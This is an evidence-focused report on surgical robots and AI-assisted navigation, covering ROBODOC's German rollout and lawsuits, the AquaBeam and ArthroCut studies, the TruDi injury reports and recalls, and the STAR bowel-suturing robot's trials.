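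In current knee operations with this type of robot, the surgeon keeps working while the robot mills the bone. At the teaching hospital described in *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?*, the surgeon checks that the virtual knee matches the real one, clamps the robot to the leg and can revise the plan during the operation. While the robot cuts, the surgeon protects the surrounding soft tissue and clears away pieces of bone. Some newer systems follow the bone as it moves, which could make rigid clamping unnecessary. *Real-time intraoperative motion-following robotic assistance improves efficiency and accuracy* reports good results from one of them, though the comparison was retrospective.

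### How ROBODOC spread through Germany

Integrated Surgical Systems could not sell ROBODOC in the United States in the 1990s because the FDA wanted more clinical evidence. German law let hospitals use such a device without clinical trials, and in 1994 a trauma hospital in Frankfurt became the first in Europe to adopt ROBODOC. By then the developers had tested the robot in 26 dogs and a pilot study of ten patients. A randomised American trial of about 140 patients was nearly finished, but nobody had long-term results.

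The Frankfurt hospital assured patients on its website that there were no complications specific to the robot. Regional broadcasters reported enthusiastically on the robot, and patients began asking for the operation. Sixty German hospitals eventually bought a ROBODOC, and 33 installed CASPAR, a competing robot from the German company Maquet.

About 10,000 people in Germany had a ROBODOC hip operation between 1994 and 2004. Of these, 4,931 had it in Frankfurt, so the other hospitals averaged only about 85 operations each. Many surgical teams therefore had little practice with a complicated machine. Some specialists objected early, including a group of joint replacement surgeons who warned against robotic operations at a press conference in 1999, but they had little effect.

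### The trial by Honl and colleagues

The first randomised German evidence was published nine years after the first German operation. *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement* (Honl, Dierk and colleagues, 2003) assigned 154 patients to ROBODOC or to conventional surgery with the same type of implant and followed them for two years.

| | ROBODOC | By hand |
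|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 74 | 80 |
| Robotic procedure abandoned because the system failed | 13 (18%) | – |
| Average operating time | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Average difference in leg length afterwards | 1.8 mm | 9.6 mm |
| Hip dislocated | 11 of 61 (18%) | 3 of 80 (4%) |
| Second operation for repeated dislocation or severe limping | 8 of 61 (13%) | 0 of 78 |

As its makers had promised, the robot placed the stem more accurately, and the patients' legs matched better in length. Patients in the robotic group scored somewhat better on hip function during the first year, but the advantage had disappeared by the second. However, their risk of dislocation was much higher.

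The dislocation results exclude the 13 patients whose surgeons had to finish by hand, which weakens the randomisation but does not explain the difference. Even if none of those 13 had a dislocation, the rate among everyone assigned to the robot would be 15%, about four times the rate in the manual group. The trial covered one hospital and two surgeons, so the size of the effect elsewhere is less certain.

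### Damage from the cutter and damage from the access

In all the second operations, Honl and colleagues found a torn tendon of the gluteus medius, the muscle that runs from the pelvis to the top of the femur and steadies the hip when a person stands on one leg. They blamed the dislocations on muscle damage. An inaccurate cavity is an unlikely cause, because the robot had positioned the stems better than the surgeons did by hand.

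The operation could have injured the muscle in several ways. The robot needed a larger opening than a surgeon with a rasp, which Caetano da Rosa links to bigger wounds and greater blood loss. *No functional impairment after Robodoc total hip arthroplasty* describes how the leg holder forced the hip into an extreme position, which might also weaken the muscles that move the leg outwards. But when the researchers compared the gait of 25 ROBODOC patients with that of 25 conventional patients six months after surgery, they found no significant difference in this movement.

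The cutter may also have done some of the damage directly. Ludwig Zichner, an orthopaedic surgeon who reoperated on several ROBODOC patients, said the milling had destroyed a lot of soft tissue. At a 1997 meeting of ROBODOC users, another surgeon, Michael Nogler, had discussed the problems of cutting through the greater trochanter, the part of the femur where the gluteus medius attaches.

The evidence points more towards access than towards faulty cutting, but the two are hard to separate because the rigid arm needed a large opening to have a clear path to the bone. The surgeon's route also matters. *Clinical, functional, and radiological outcomes*, a review of randomised hip trials, reports that Honl's surgeons reached the joint from the front and side, close to the gluteus medius, while those in the first American trial went in from behind. The robot may have been considerably more dangerous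 to this muscle with one approach than with the other.

Approving the plan could not have protected the muscle, because the plan described only the bone and the implant. The robot could not tell muscle from bone, so the surgeon had to keep soft tissue out of the cutter's way. The surgeon could also approve a poor plan, which the robot would then carry out exactly. According to Zichner, if the surgeon chose a very tight fit, the cutter removed all the tissue inside the femur that could have formed new bone around the stem.

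### Lawsuits and withdrawal

In January 2003 the magazine *Der Spiegel* published an article in which patients described being crippled by the operation and most of the specialists interviewed opposed the robot. That month a campaign group was founded by Erna-Maria Götz, a patient whose 1997 surgery had left her with wasted muscles and a permanent limp. A year later no German hospital was using ROBODOC. In April 2004 the medical advisory service of the German health insurers reviewed 60 publications and concluded that the method was experimental at best. It found no proof that the robot was better than surgery by hand, and it found signs that complications were more common.

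About 200 legal claims were pending in 2007. A California court had refused to hear a case against the manufacturer because the patients, doctors and hospitals were all German. In Germany, patients generally had to prove that a serious error in their own treatment had injured them, which was difficult when the surgeon had followed the usual procedure.

Germany's highest civil court decided one claim in June 2006. The judgment, Bundesgerichtshof's *VI ZR 323/04* (2006), concerns a woman whose operation in 1995 took five and a half hours. The stem was in exactly the right place, but she had an injured sciatic nerve and lasting problems with her leg and foot. A medical expert explained that the nerve can overstretch while the surgeon fits the new socket. That part of the operation was manual, so her injury is weak evidence against the robot's cutting.

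The court held that doctors may use a new method only if they tell the patient clearly that it may carry unknown risks, which the hospital had not done. The patient still lost her case, because doctors had warned her that conventional surgery could cause nerve damage, and that was the harm she suffered. The ruling nevertheless set a useful standard for later robots, since patients who hear only about a machine's accuracy cannot weigh dangers that nobody has studied yet.

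Caetano da Rosa suggests that German hospitals might still have been using ROBODOC in 2007 if patients had not protested. That is plausible, since the hospitals stopped after bad publicity and not because their own monitoring had found a problem. She also points out that it would have taken about 15 years to show whether the implants lasted longer, which was too long for any manufacturer to wait. But a trial of 154 people, 1.5% of the number treated in Germany, revealed the dislocations within two years. Hospitals could have run such a trial in the mid-1990s, before most of the German patients had their operations.

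### Later results in hips and knees

Other studies of ROBODOC were more favourable. In its two American trials, patients had equivalent hip scores with robotic and manual surgery, and the FDA cleared the machine in 2008. Surgeons in Osaka compared 75 hips milled by ROBODOC with 71 rasped by hand, and followed them for at least five years. The robotic group had more consistent leg lengths and lost less bone around the top of the stem. Its clinical scores were slightly better at two and three years but not at five. *Evidence for robots*, a review, cites a trial of 71 patients in which the robot group had fewer severe embolic events, in which material enters the bloodstream and can block a vessel.

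These results make it unlikely that milling a femur by robot is inherently harmful. As in the favorable half of Honl's results, the robot was more precise, but patients eventually scored no better on the usual measures. If greater precision does make implants last longer, five years is probably too short to see it.

Surgeons have also used ROBODOC for knee replacements since 2000. *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* reports that in the first 100 operations in Frankfurt, the leg's alignment matched the plan in 97 and was within 1° of it in the other three. The surgeon had to finish five by hand because of technical problems, a much lower proportion than in Honl's hip trial.

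The main trial of TSolution One in the knee, described in an FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces, involved 115 patients at six American hospitals. None of the patients had any of seven serious complications that together affect about 7.6% of knee replacement patients. With no cases in 115 patients, the true rate is probably below about 2.6%. In 15 patients (13%), the leg was 3° or more from the planned alignment, compared with 32% in published studies of manual surgery.

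The comparison with manual surgery is weak because the trial had no control group. Its surgeons may have been better than average, and it excluded patients with severe deformities. The trial also counted deviations from each patient's plan, while the published figure for manual surgery counted deviations from a straight leg. Liow, Chin and colleagues (2017), in *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty*, found little high-quality long-term evidence that robotic knee replacement works better, and raised questions about radiation from the scan, longer operations and cost.

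### The AquaBeam: a map drawn on live ultrasound

The AquaBeam, made by the US company PROCEPT BioRobotics, uses a similar division of work on soft tissue. It treats an enlarged prostate, which can squeeze the urethra and make it hard to urinate. In the standard operation, transurethral resection, a surgeon passes an instrument up the urethra and removes the excess tissue with an electrically heated loop. The AquaBeam removes it with a high-pressure jet of salt water.

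The surgeon inserts the jet through the urethra and an ultrasound probe into the rectum, and holders keep both in place. The surgeon then marks on the ultrasound image how far the jet should cut at each point along the prostate, sparing the area around the ejaculatory ducts and the muscle that holds back urine. The robot moves the jet and adjusts its strength to follow this map. The surgeon watches on ultrasound, controls the jet with a foot pedal and can stop it at any time.

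The AquaBeam largely avoids the problem of shifting soft tissue because the surgeon draws the map with the instruments already in position and the cutting takes only a few minutes. The surgeon does not have to match an old scan to a patient who is now lying differently.

The WATER trial, which the manufacturer sponsored, compared the AquaBeam with standard resection in 181 men with prostates of 30 to 80 millilitres. Two men had the robotic treatment for every one who had the standard operation. Neither the men nor the staff who assessed them afterwards knew which they had received. Peter Gilling and colleagues published the six-month results in 2018:

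- **Symptoms.** Scores on a 35-point scale fell by 16.9 points with the AquaBeam and 15.1 with resection, which was enough to show that the robot was no worse.
- **Complications.** Within three months, 26% of the AquaBeam group and 42% of the resection group had a complication that counted towards the trial's main safety measure. Much of the difference came from problems with ejaculation. Among sexually active men, 10% lost the ability to ejaculate after the robotic treatment and 36% after resection.
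- **Time.** Removing the tissue took 4 minutes instead of 27, but the whole operation took about as long (33 and 36 minutes) because of the set-up and the work afterwards.

This evidence is stronger than that for any of the bone-milling robots, because the trial was both randomised and blinded. After five years, symptoms had improved by a similar amount in the two groups, and fewer men in the AquaBeam group had needed further treatment.

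Bleeding is the method's main weakness. A hot loop seals many blood vessels as it cuts, but water does not, so the surgeon has to stop the bleeding afterwards. In WATER II, a study of 101 men with prostates of 80 to 150 millilitres, about 6% needed a blood transfusion before they left hospital. Dean Elterman and colleagues later found a transfusion rate of 3.9% in 801 AquaBeam procedures, and then 0.8% in 2,089 procedures in which surgeons cauterised the neck of the bladder after using the jet. These were not randomised comparisons, but the drop is large, and the obvious explanation is that surgeons added a manual step while the robot's part stayed the same.

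### ArthroCut: software that chooses the movements

ROBODOC and TSolution One follow a cutting path that software calculates in advance. In *ArthroCut*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced that path with an AI model that selects each movement during the operation. They started with a vision-language model, similar to a chatbot that can also interpret images, and trained it on recordings of 21 knee replacements that surgeons had performed with a commercial robot. The recordings included 23,205 pairs of colour and depth images, the patients' scans, and the tracked positions of the bones and the robot.

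The model combines the scan and the planned cuts with live images and tracking data. It issues a command to move, align the tool or cut, along with the relevant measurements. A separate set of rules blocks commands that are unsafe or make no sense in the current situation. For example, the rules block a cut command until the tool is correctly aligned. Each decision takes about 0.3 seconds.

The researchers tested ArthroCut in seven runs on an artificial knee, with six cuts in each. They counted a result as successful if the surface was on average within 1.5 millimetres of the plan. The model succeeded in all seven attempts at four of the cuts, but in only four of seven at the other two, the cut across the shin bone and a small bevel at the back of the femur. (In their discussion, Lu and colleagues name the bevel at the front as a weak point too, which contradicts their own results table.)

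The reported average success rate of 86% is the share of individual cuts that succeeded (36 of 42), but a patient needs all six cuts to succeed. Since the shin bone cut failed in three runs, at most four of the seven knees could have been fully successful, and possibly only one if the bevel cut failed in different runs. A cut that deviates by 1.5 millimetres on average can still have a deeper gouge in one spot.

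Live data made the biggest difference. The same model succeeded 12% of the time with the scan data alone, 68% with the live data alone and 86% with both. This suggests the approach could eventually help a robot respond to a bone that has moved. But the test involved no blood, muscle or ligaments. ArthroCut also depends on stable tracking, so it may fail if a marker comes loose or someone blocks the camera's view.

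A surgeon using such a system could still approve the position of the six cuts beforehand and stop the robot during the operation, but could not review the movements in advance because the model would not have generated them yet. The surgeon would therefore approve less than with TSolution One, and safety would depend more on the rules that block bad commands.

### The first cataract operations by robot

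Cataract surgery requires even finer movements. The surgeon makes a small cut in the cornea, removes the clouded lens and replaces it with an artificial one. In 2025 Uday Devgan, an eye surgeon in Los Angeles, and a colleague treated ten patients with Polaris, a robot made by Horizon Surgical Systems. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World’s First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* (2025) calls this the first human trial of robotic cataract surgery and reports no adverse events.

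The surgeon controls Polaris from a console in the operating room while viewing the eye in three dimensions. Robotic arms make the incisions and remove the lens, and the surgeon implants the new one. In laboratory tests, the tool tip was accurate to 0.053 millimetres. Polaris combines a camera with optical coherence tomography, which uses light to produce cross-sections of the eye. AI software identifies the tissues and helps guide the arms. In the first version, one arm held the eye still while the other worked inside it, much as a leg holder keeps the leg still for a bone mill.

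Guttman Krader's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* reports that Devgan controlled Polaris throughout five of these operations and combined control with supervision in the other five, so the robot was not fully autonomous in any of them. Neither account specifies which steps the robot carried out under supervision, so it is unclear how much autonomy the trial tested. By June 2026 the company had made the robot smaller and added a second arm that works inside the eye.

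Devgan told Guttman Krader he was completely certain that an autonomous robot would outperform the top 1% of cataract surgeons during his career. He may be right, but a trial of ten operations with no comparison group doesn't justify that certainty. Even with no complications in ten patients, the true complication rate could be as high as one in four, and cataract surgery by hand is already very safe.

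He expects surgeons to keep supervising every operation, perhaps from thousands of miles away. A distant surgeon could approve a plan or press stop, but could not finish the operation by hand if the robot failed with its instruments inside the eye. Honl's surgeons had to finish by hand in 13 of their 74 robotic operations.

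## The TruDi navigation system after machine learning was added

A surgical navigation system shows the surgeon where the tip of an instrument is on a scan of the patient. It does not hold or move anything, so it would count as level 0 on the scale of autonomy. The TruDi Navigation System, which the US company Acclarent sells for ear, nose and throat surgery, works this way. Acclarent added machine learning to it in 2021, and the FDA then received many more reports of malfunctions and injuries than before.

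### How TruDi locates an instrument

The sinuses are air-filled spaces in the bones of the face and skull. When they are chronically inflamed, a surgeon can widen their openings with thin instruments passed through the nostrils, or with a small balloon in an operation called sinuplasty. The sinuses lie against the eye sockets and the floor of the brain. The optic nerves and the carotid arteries, which supply the brain, run beside the deepest sinus. The bone separating the sinuses from these structures is less than a millimetre thick in places, so an instrument a few millimetres off course can enter an artery or the lining of the brain.

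Innolitics reproduces the FDA's summary of the version cleared in January 2020, which describes the following steps:

1. The surgeon loads a CT or MRI scan made before the operation.
2. The surgeon uses a probe on the patient's face to match the scan to the head, the same registration step as with a bone mill.
3. A pad generates a weak magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip. The software calculates the tip's position from this current ten times a second.
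4. A tracker on the forehead corrects for movements of the head.
5. The screen shows the tip as an icon on the scan.

The specification allows a root-mean-square error of up to 2 millimetres. This is a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight, so individual errors can exceed 2 millimetres. If errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely in every direction, a system that just meets the specification would be off by more than 3.2 millimetres about one time in 20. TruDi did better in tests, with an average error of 0.55 millimetres on the bench and 1.1 millimetres in simulated operations. The manufacturer also tested it on cadavers, but the FDA did not require data from patients.

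### What the machine learning does

Acclarent (2021) announced two new functions. TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the scan, so the system can alert the surgeon when an instrument gets close to one. TruPath calculates the shortest path that does not cross bone between two points.

The magnetic tracking still locates the instrument, and neither function does this as Acclarent describes them. A proximity alert needs both the right label and the right position, so labelling an artery correctly doesn't help if the system has the wrong position for the instrument's tip.

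Little public information is available on how well the labelling works. Innolitics also has the FDA's summary of the next version, cleared in July 2023. The summary lists manual label editing and a three-dimensional view of the path among the improvements, but does not mention machine learning or give any figure for the labels' accuracy.

### The reports and the lawsuits

Reuters investigated TruDi and other AI-enabled devices in February 2026, and Tuoi Tre News carried its full account in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). In the roughly three years before machine learning was added, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven TruDi malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly when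 the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Fluid from around the brain leaked through one patient's nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after injuries to a major artery.

Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had a sinuplasty in June 2022. Her suit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon and that an injured carotid artery led to a clot and a stroke. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Donna Fernihough had a stroke on the day of her sinuplasty in May 2023, after a carotid artery allegedly burst.

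Fernihough's suit also alleges that Acclarent wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool", that the surgeon had warned the company of unresolved problems, and that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these claims, because a court order keeps the supporting material confidential.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what Acclarent measured. If the goal was to label four out of five structures correctly, that goal was far too low for surgery next to the brain. But developers often score this kind of software by how much its outline of a structure overlaps an expert's. For an artery 5 millimetres wide, an outline of the right size that was shifted sideways by 0.8 millimetres would score about 80%. An error of that size still matters near a carotid artery, but it is much smaller than the allegation suggests.

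Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi. The FDA's 2020 summary names Biosense Webster, another Johnson & Johnson company, as the manufacturer. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between TruDi or its AI and any injury. Integra says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

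No court appears to have decided whether TruDi caused either stroke. The Texas Court of Appeals' *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (2024) directed a trial court to withdraw an order it had granted to Ralph, but did not address the cause of her injury. Both suits were ongoing in February 2026. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1528* (2026), an entry on Fernihough's case created that June, mentions no ruling or settlement.

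### Did the AI cause the increase?

Even allowing for the longer period, reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 24. The increase began after Acclarent added the AI, so it is reasonable to suspect the AI. However, most of the alleged injuries involved a wrong instrument position, and the system determines position through magnetic tracking and registration.

Two recalls show that TruDi could display an instrument in the wrong position for reasons with no known connection to machine learning. In November 2021, six weeks after the AI launch, Acclarent recalled 1,543 suction instruments because it had calibrated them incorrectly. RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021), a copy of the FDA's record, lists damage to the carotid artery among the possible results. The lot numbers look like dates from March 2019 to July 2021. If they are, Acclarent's supplier made all of these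 instruments before the AI was released.

The second recall came in September 2023 and covered 141 units. With certain software versions, the screen showed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists a software design change as the cause and does not mention machine learning.

That recall also suggests how both sides could be partly right. Adding AI to a product changes its software, which can break something else, including the code that places the icon on the scan. Patients could then be injured because Acclarent added AI, even if the machine-learning model itself worked correctly. The test results show no sign of a lasting loss of accuracy, since the average error in simulated operations was 1.1 millimetres in the 2020 version and 1.2 in the 2023 version. But these tests would not reveal a fault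 that affected only one instrument or an interim software version.

The 2020 clearance also extended the system's use from the sinuses to the base of the skull, where mistakes are more dangerous. Surgeons probably used TruDi less in its first three years, when it was new, than they did later. In the 2023 recall notice, hospitals were asked to report any problems to the company, which may have increased the number of reports.

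There are too few reported injuries to distinguish between these explanations. If surgeons used TruDi twice as often per year after the change and the risk per operation stayed the same, there would be about a one-in-six chance that at most one of the 11 injuries fell in the earlier period. The increase in total reports is much too large to be due to chance, but greater use and more diligent reporting could explain some or all of it.

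The FDA has received similar reports about other navigation systems. From 2018 to 2022, its database received 1,565 reports about sinus navigation systems of all makes. They included 427 problems with imprecision, 14 leaks of brain fluid and four injuries inside the skull. Acclarent advertised TruDi in 2021 as the only such system with AI, so most of these problems probably had nothing to do with AI.

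The two strokes are also weaker evidence than two unrelated cases would be, because the same surgeon performed both operations. Anything particular to his practice, such as how often he used TruDi or how his team set it up, could have affected both patients. He had consulted for Acclarent since 2014 and received more than $550,000 from it through 2024.

Investigators would need several facts that are not public:

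| Missing information | Why it matters | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of TruDi operations each year | Shows whether the risk per operation rose or only the use | Manufacturer, from sales of single-use parts |
| Software version, and whether TruSeg or TruPath was on | The AI functions cannot have misled a surgeon who was not using them | Hospital and manufacturer |
| Which reports describe the same incident | The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one event | FDA and manufacturer |
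| When each incident happened and why someone reported it | A recall or lawsuit can prompt reports of older cases | Manufacturer's complaint files |
| The instrument's true position at the time of injury | Shows whether the display was wrong | Scans after surgery, video from the operation |

The most direct test would be to run the injured patients' original scans through the same software version and have independent surgeons check the labels and paths. If the software had labelled the artery correctly, investigators could examine the tracking next. The tracking may be harder to reconstruct because, according to the FDA's 2023 summary, the previous version could not archive patient data, and both strokes happened before the FDA cleared the new one.

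The best evidence on whether the AI caused the overall increase would compare injuries per operation at hospitals that installed it at different times and at hospitals that used other navigation systems. If the AI was responsible, the injury rate should have risen at each hospital after installation and not elsewhere.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

A broader study is sometimes cited alongside the TruDi reports. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices on the FDA's AI list with its recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving only 60 devices (6.3%). The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement (109 recalls).

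Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance. Reuters described this as about twice the recall rate of all devices authorised under similar rules. The comparison is with an earlier study of 510(k) devices in general and concerns how soon recalls happened, so it does not mean that AI devices were twice as likely to be recalled. Only 3.4% of AI devices had a recall in their first year.

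The early timing of the recalls may also be partly an artefact. Many AI devices were still new in 2024, so any later recalls had not happened yet, which raises the share of early ones. A few devices with many recalls could also raise that share, as the recalled devices averaged three recalls each.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times higher for devices with no reported clinical validation. A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), makes this less certain. It followed 903 devices, of which 43 were recalled after a median of 458 days. It estimated that missing information about clinical studies raised the risk of recall by 39%, but the plausible range ran from a 16% reduction to 3.5 times the risk.

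Neither study provides much information about TruDi, and both may have left it out. According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency compiles its list mainly by searching public documents for AI-related terms, and TruDi's 2020 and 2023 summaries contain none. The list has since grown quickly, reaching 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

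Reviewing each report can greatly change how many errors are attributed to a device, as it did for Medtronic's heart monitors. At least 16 reports claimed that the monitors' AI had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic, which has an interest in the outcome, told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 episodes and found that the device had missed only one.

### When the surgeon cannot see the tip

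Surgeons are supposed to check a navigation system against what they can see. A surgeon can touch a bony landmark visible through the endoscope, a thin camera, and see whether the icon lands on the same spot. The 2021 recall notice relied on this check when it warned of injury "if the surgeon does not detect the accuracy error".

The check works only where the camera can see. Blood may cover the view, and the tip may be behind a bony wall or inside a narrow opening. UTHealth (2017) describes the sensors in an earlier Acclarent system as small enough to pass through hollow instruments, which allows tracking in places the surgeon can't see. Those are the places where the surgeon most needs navigation and has the least chance of noticing an error in it.

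The system can be accurate at the front of the nose but wrong deeper in. If the registration is rotated by 1° around a point on the face, the icon will be about 1.4 millimetres off at a depth of 80 millimetres. The forehead tracker can also slip after the surgeon checks the system, or the next instrument may be badly calibrated.

A surgeon who trusts a wrong display can therefore injure a patient with a movement that seems careful and correct. Ralph's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If that is true, the display may have been wrong, or the surgeon may have misread a correct one.

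Proximity alerts could make this worse through automation bias, because surgeons may assume they are at a safe distance when no alert sounds. The AI could therefore contribute to an injury even if it calculated every position correctly. The public accounts do not show whether this happened with TruDi.

Some newer systems draw the anatomy directly on the live video. *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, 2026) describes TESSA, a system for keyhole joint surgery that uses AI to build a three-dimensional model from the patient's scan and overlays it on the video. If the model is badly out of place, the surgeon may notice that its edges do not match the visible bone. The surgeon cannot check structures hidden behind the bone this way and still has to trust the software about them.

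## The STAR robot and autonomous stitching of bowel

Unlike a bone mill, a robot that stitches bowel cannot follow a plan made before the operation. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, an overview of autonomous surgery, lists breathing, bowel contractions, deformation and the similar texture of different organs among the obstacles for a robot. Blood can also hide the tissue. Each stitch pulls the tissue into a slightly different shape, so even a plan made at the start of stitching may be out of date a few stitches later.

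Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Children's National, a hospital in Washington, DC, built the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) to sew bowel together under supervision. The robot makes its plan during the operation and checks the plan after every stitch. The researchers have published tests on living pigs, pig tissue and artificial bowel.

### Joining two ends of bowel

After removing a diseased piece of intestine, a surgeon has to join the two open ends. This join is called an anastomosis. If it leaks, bowel contents escape into the abdomen. In Scientific American's *Robot Surgeon Successfully Sews Pig Intestine*, Peter Kim, a surgeon on the STAR team, said a significant leak makes death three to ten times more likely. About 1–3% of joins between the small and large intestine leak, as do up to 20% of those near the rectum.

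The STAR team judged a join by several measures:

- the spacing between neighbouring stitches
- the bite depth, which is the distance from a stitch to the cut edge
- the number of times someone had to reposition the needle
- the pressure at which the join leaks
- how wide the channel through the bowel remains
- the time taken

The researchers compared consistency using the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. If stitches are 3 millimetres apart on average with a standard deviation of 0.6 millimetres, the coefficient is 20%.

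### Planning, stitching and planning again

Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) describe the keyhole version of STAR in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*. One robot arm holds the cameras and another holds a suturing tool. The tool drives a needle in a circle and keeps it inside the mechanism, so the robot has less need to get its bearings again after each stitch, as ASME's *Robot Performs Laparoscopic Surgery* explains. The work proceeds as follows:

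1. The surgical team attaches fluorescent markers to the corners of the cut bowel. A near-infrared camera can detect them through blood or a thin layer of tissue.
2. The operator asks for a plan. The software tracks the markers and waits for the pause at the end of a breath. A neural network detects the pause from the last two seconds of movement, and was right 90% of the time in pigs.
3. A projector casts a pattern onto the still tissue, and a camera uses it to build a three-dimensional model of the surface.
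4. The software plans stitches 3 millimetres apart between the markers. It offers one plan with even spacing and another with extra stitches in the corners to prevent leaks. It also warns the operator if the tool is likely to hit the tissue.
5. The operator chooses and approves a plan.
6. The robot places a stitch, waits for an assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulls the stitch tight.
7. The camera takes another picture. If any marker has moved more than 3 millimetres, the software recommends a new plan. Otherwise it suggests continuing with the old one.

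A shift of more than 3 millimetres is over half the size of the tool's jaw, so the next stitch could miss.

The robot also has to reach the tissue while it is still. If a breath lasts *T* seconds and the tool is a distance *d* away, moving at an average speed *v*, the robot needs *d*/*v* seconds to get there. It therefore starts moving at

*t* = *nT* − *d*/*v*

where *n* is the first breath for which that moment is still in the future. At 14 breaths a minute, *T* is about 4.3 seconds, and the tissue stays still for about 1.1 of them. The needle takes 0.5 seconds to pass through. The calculation assumes regular breathing, which is reasonable for an anaesthetised patient on a ventilator.

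The robot checks whether the markers have moved, but not whether the stitch is good. It has no sensor to detect whether both layers of bowel are in the jaw, and it cannot measure the force at the tool's tip. The operator has to notice a missed stitch on two-dimensional video, adjust the tool's position and repeat the stitch. Since the robot works one stitch at a time, the operator has a better chance of correcting an error than someone watching a bone mill. However, no step in the cycle deals with bleeding.

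### The open-surgery experiments of 2016

STAR's first operations on living animals were simpler. In *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery*, Shademan, Decker and colleagues (2016) tested it in open surgery, with the bowel held steady outside the body. The software produced only one plan, did not account for breathing and did not suggest replanning. According to Popular Science's *Autonomous Robot Performs Successful Surgery On Living Pig*, surgeons programmed the ideal spacing, tension and number of stitches beforehand.

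Five surgeons did the same task by open surgery, keyhole surgery and with a surgeon-controlled robot. STAR's stitches were more evenly spaced, and its joins withstood nearly twice as much pressure as hand-sewn ones, Scientific American reported. But STAR took 35 to 57 minutes, compared with eight for open surgery, and the number of misplaced needles did not differ significantly between the methods, according to Medical Xpress' *Scientists program robot for 'soft tissue' surgery* (2016). The paper's claim that STAR was superior to expert surgeons therefore holds for only some of its measures. The tests on living animals involved only four pigs, according to Physics Today's *Surgical robot performs first autonomous procedure* (2016).

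News reports agreed that STAR worked alone about 60% of the time, but disagreed on what the figure measured. Strickland wrote in *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* that it did the whole job by itself in 60% of trials. Saeidi and colleagues, whose team included several of the original researchers, later reported that it completed 57.8% of stitches by itself. Their figure is probably the right one, and it is much less impressive, because a robot that needs help with two in five stitches will rarely finish a whole join alone.

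Some of the help was physical, such as a person holding the thread. Kim insisted that STAR could have managed without it and compared the team to parents watching a child about to walk. Kim may be right, but the experiment did not test whether STAR could manage without help.

### Artificial bowel in 2022

Saeidi and colleagues first tested the keyhole version on artificial bowel, on a platform that imitated breathing. They loosened and tightened the threads holding the bowel three times per test to change its shape. Four surgeons did the same task with hand-held keyhole instruments and with a da Vinci robot.

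| | STAR | da Vinci | Hand-held instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Stitches | 118 | 139 | 111 |
| Needle corrections per stitch | 0.17 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| Spacing, mean ± standard deviation | 3.05 ± 0.80 mm | 1.58 ± 0.65 mm | 2.28 ± 1.04 mm |
| Coefficient of variation, spacing | 26% | 41% | 45% |
| Coefficient of variation, bite depth | 30% | 33% | 54% |
| Average time | 55 min | 32 min | 51 min |

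STAR placed 83% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt. The operator made 20 corrections, 12 of them in the corners, moving the tool by an average of 3.1 millimetres, about the planned distance between two stitches.

Whether STAR spaced its stitches more consistently than surgeons using the da Vinci depends on the measure. In millimetres, the surgeons' spacing varied less (0.65 against 0.80), but STAR had a lower coefficient of variation because its stitches were almost twice as far apart. Saeidi and colleagues reasonably chose the coefficient because closely spaced stitches vary less in absolute terms. However, they had asked the surgeons to sew as they would in a patient, so the surgeons were not aiming for 3-millimetre spacing. Leak pressure might have shown whose spacing was better, but the team reported none for the artificial bowel. They instead used MRI to image fluid flowing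 through sample joins, and found the smoothest flow through STAR's.

The comparison of needle corrections also favours the robot. A surgeon who withdraws a needle and tries again fixes the problem without help, whereas each of STAR's corrections required a person to step in. The researchers used the number of corrections to measure extra damage to the tissue, which may be fair, but it does not show that STAR needed less human skill.

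### Four pigs and one control

The team then used STAR on four living pigs. As a control, a surgeon operated on a fifth pig with hand-held keyhole instruments. The team examined the bowels after a week.

| | Leak pressure (psi) | Channel width kept | Time | Stitches | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, pig 1 | 0.23 | 85% | 60 min | 24 | 4 |
| STAR, pig 2 | 0.12 | 85% | 56 min | 17 | 7 |
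| STAR, pig 3 | 1.2 | 90% | 66 min | 24 | 11 |
| STAR, pig 4 | 1.2 | 95% | 67 min | 21 | 7 |
| Surgeon, pig 5 | 1.2 | 90% | 26 min | 21 | 9 |

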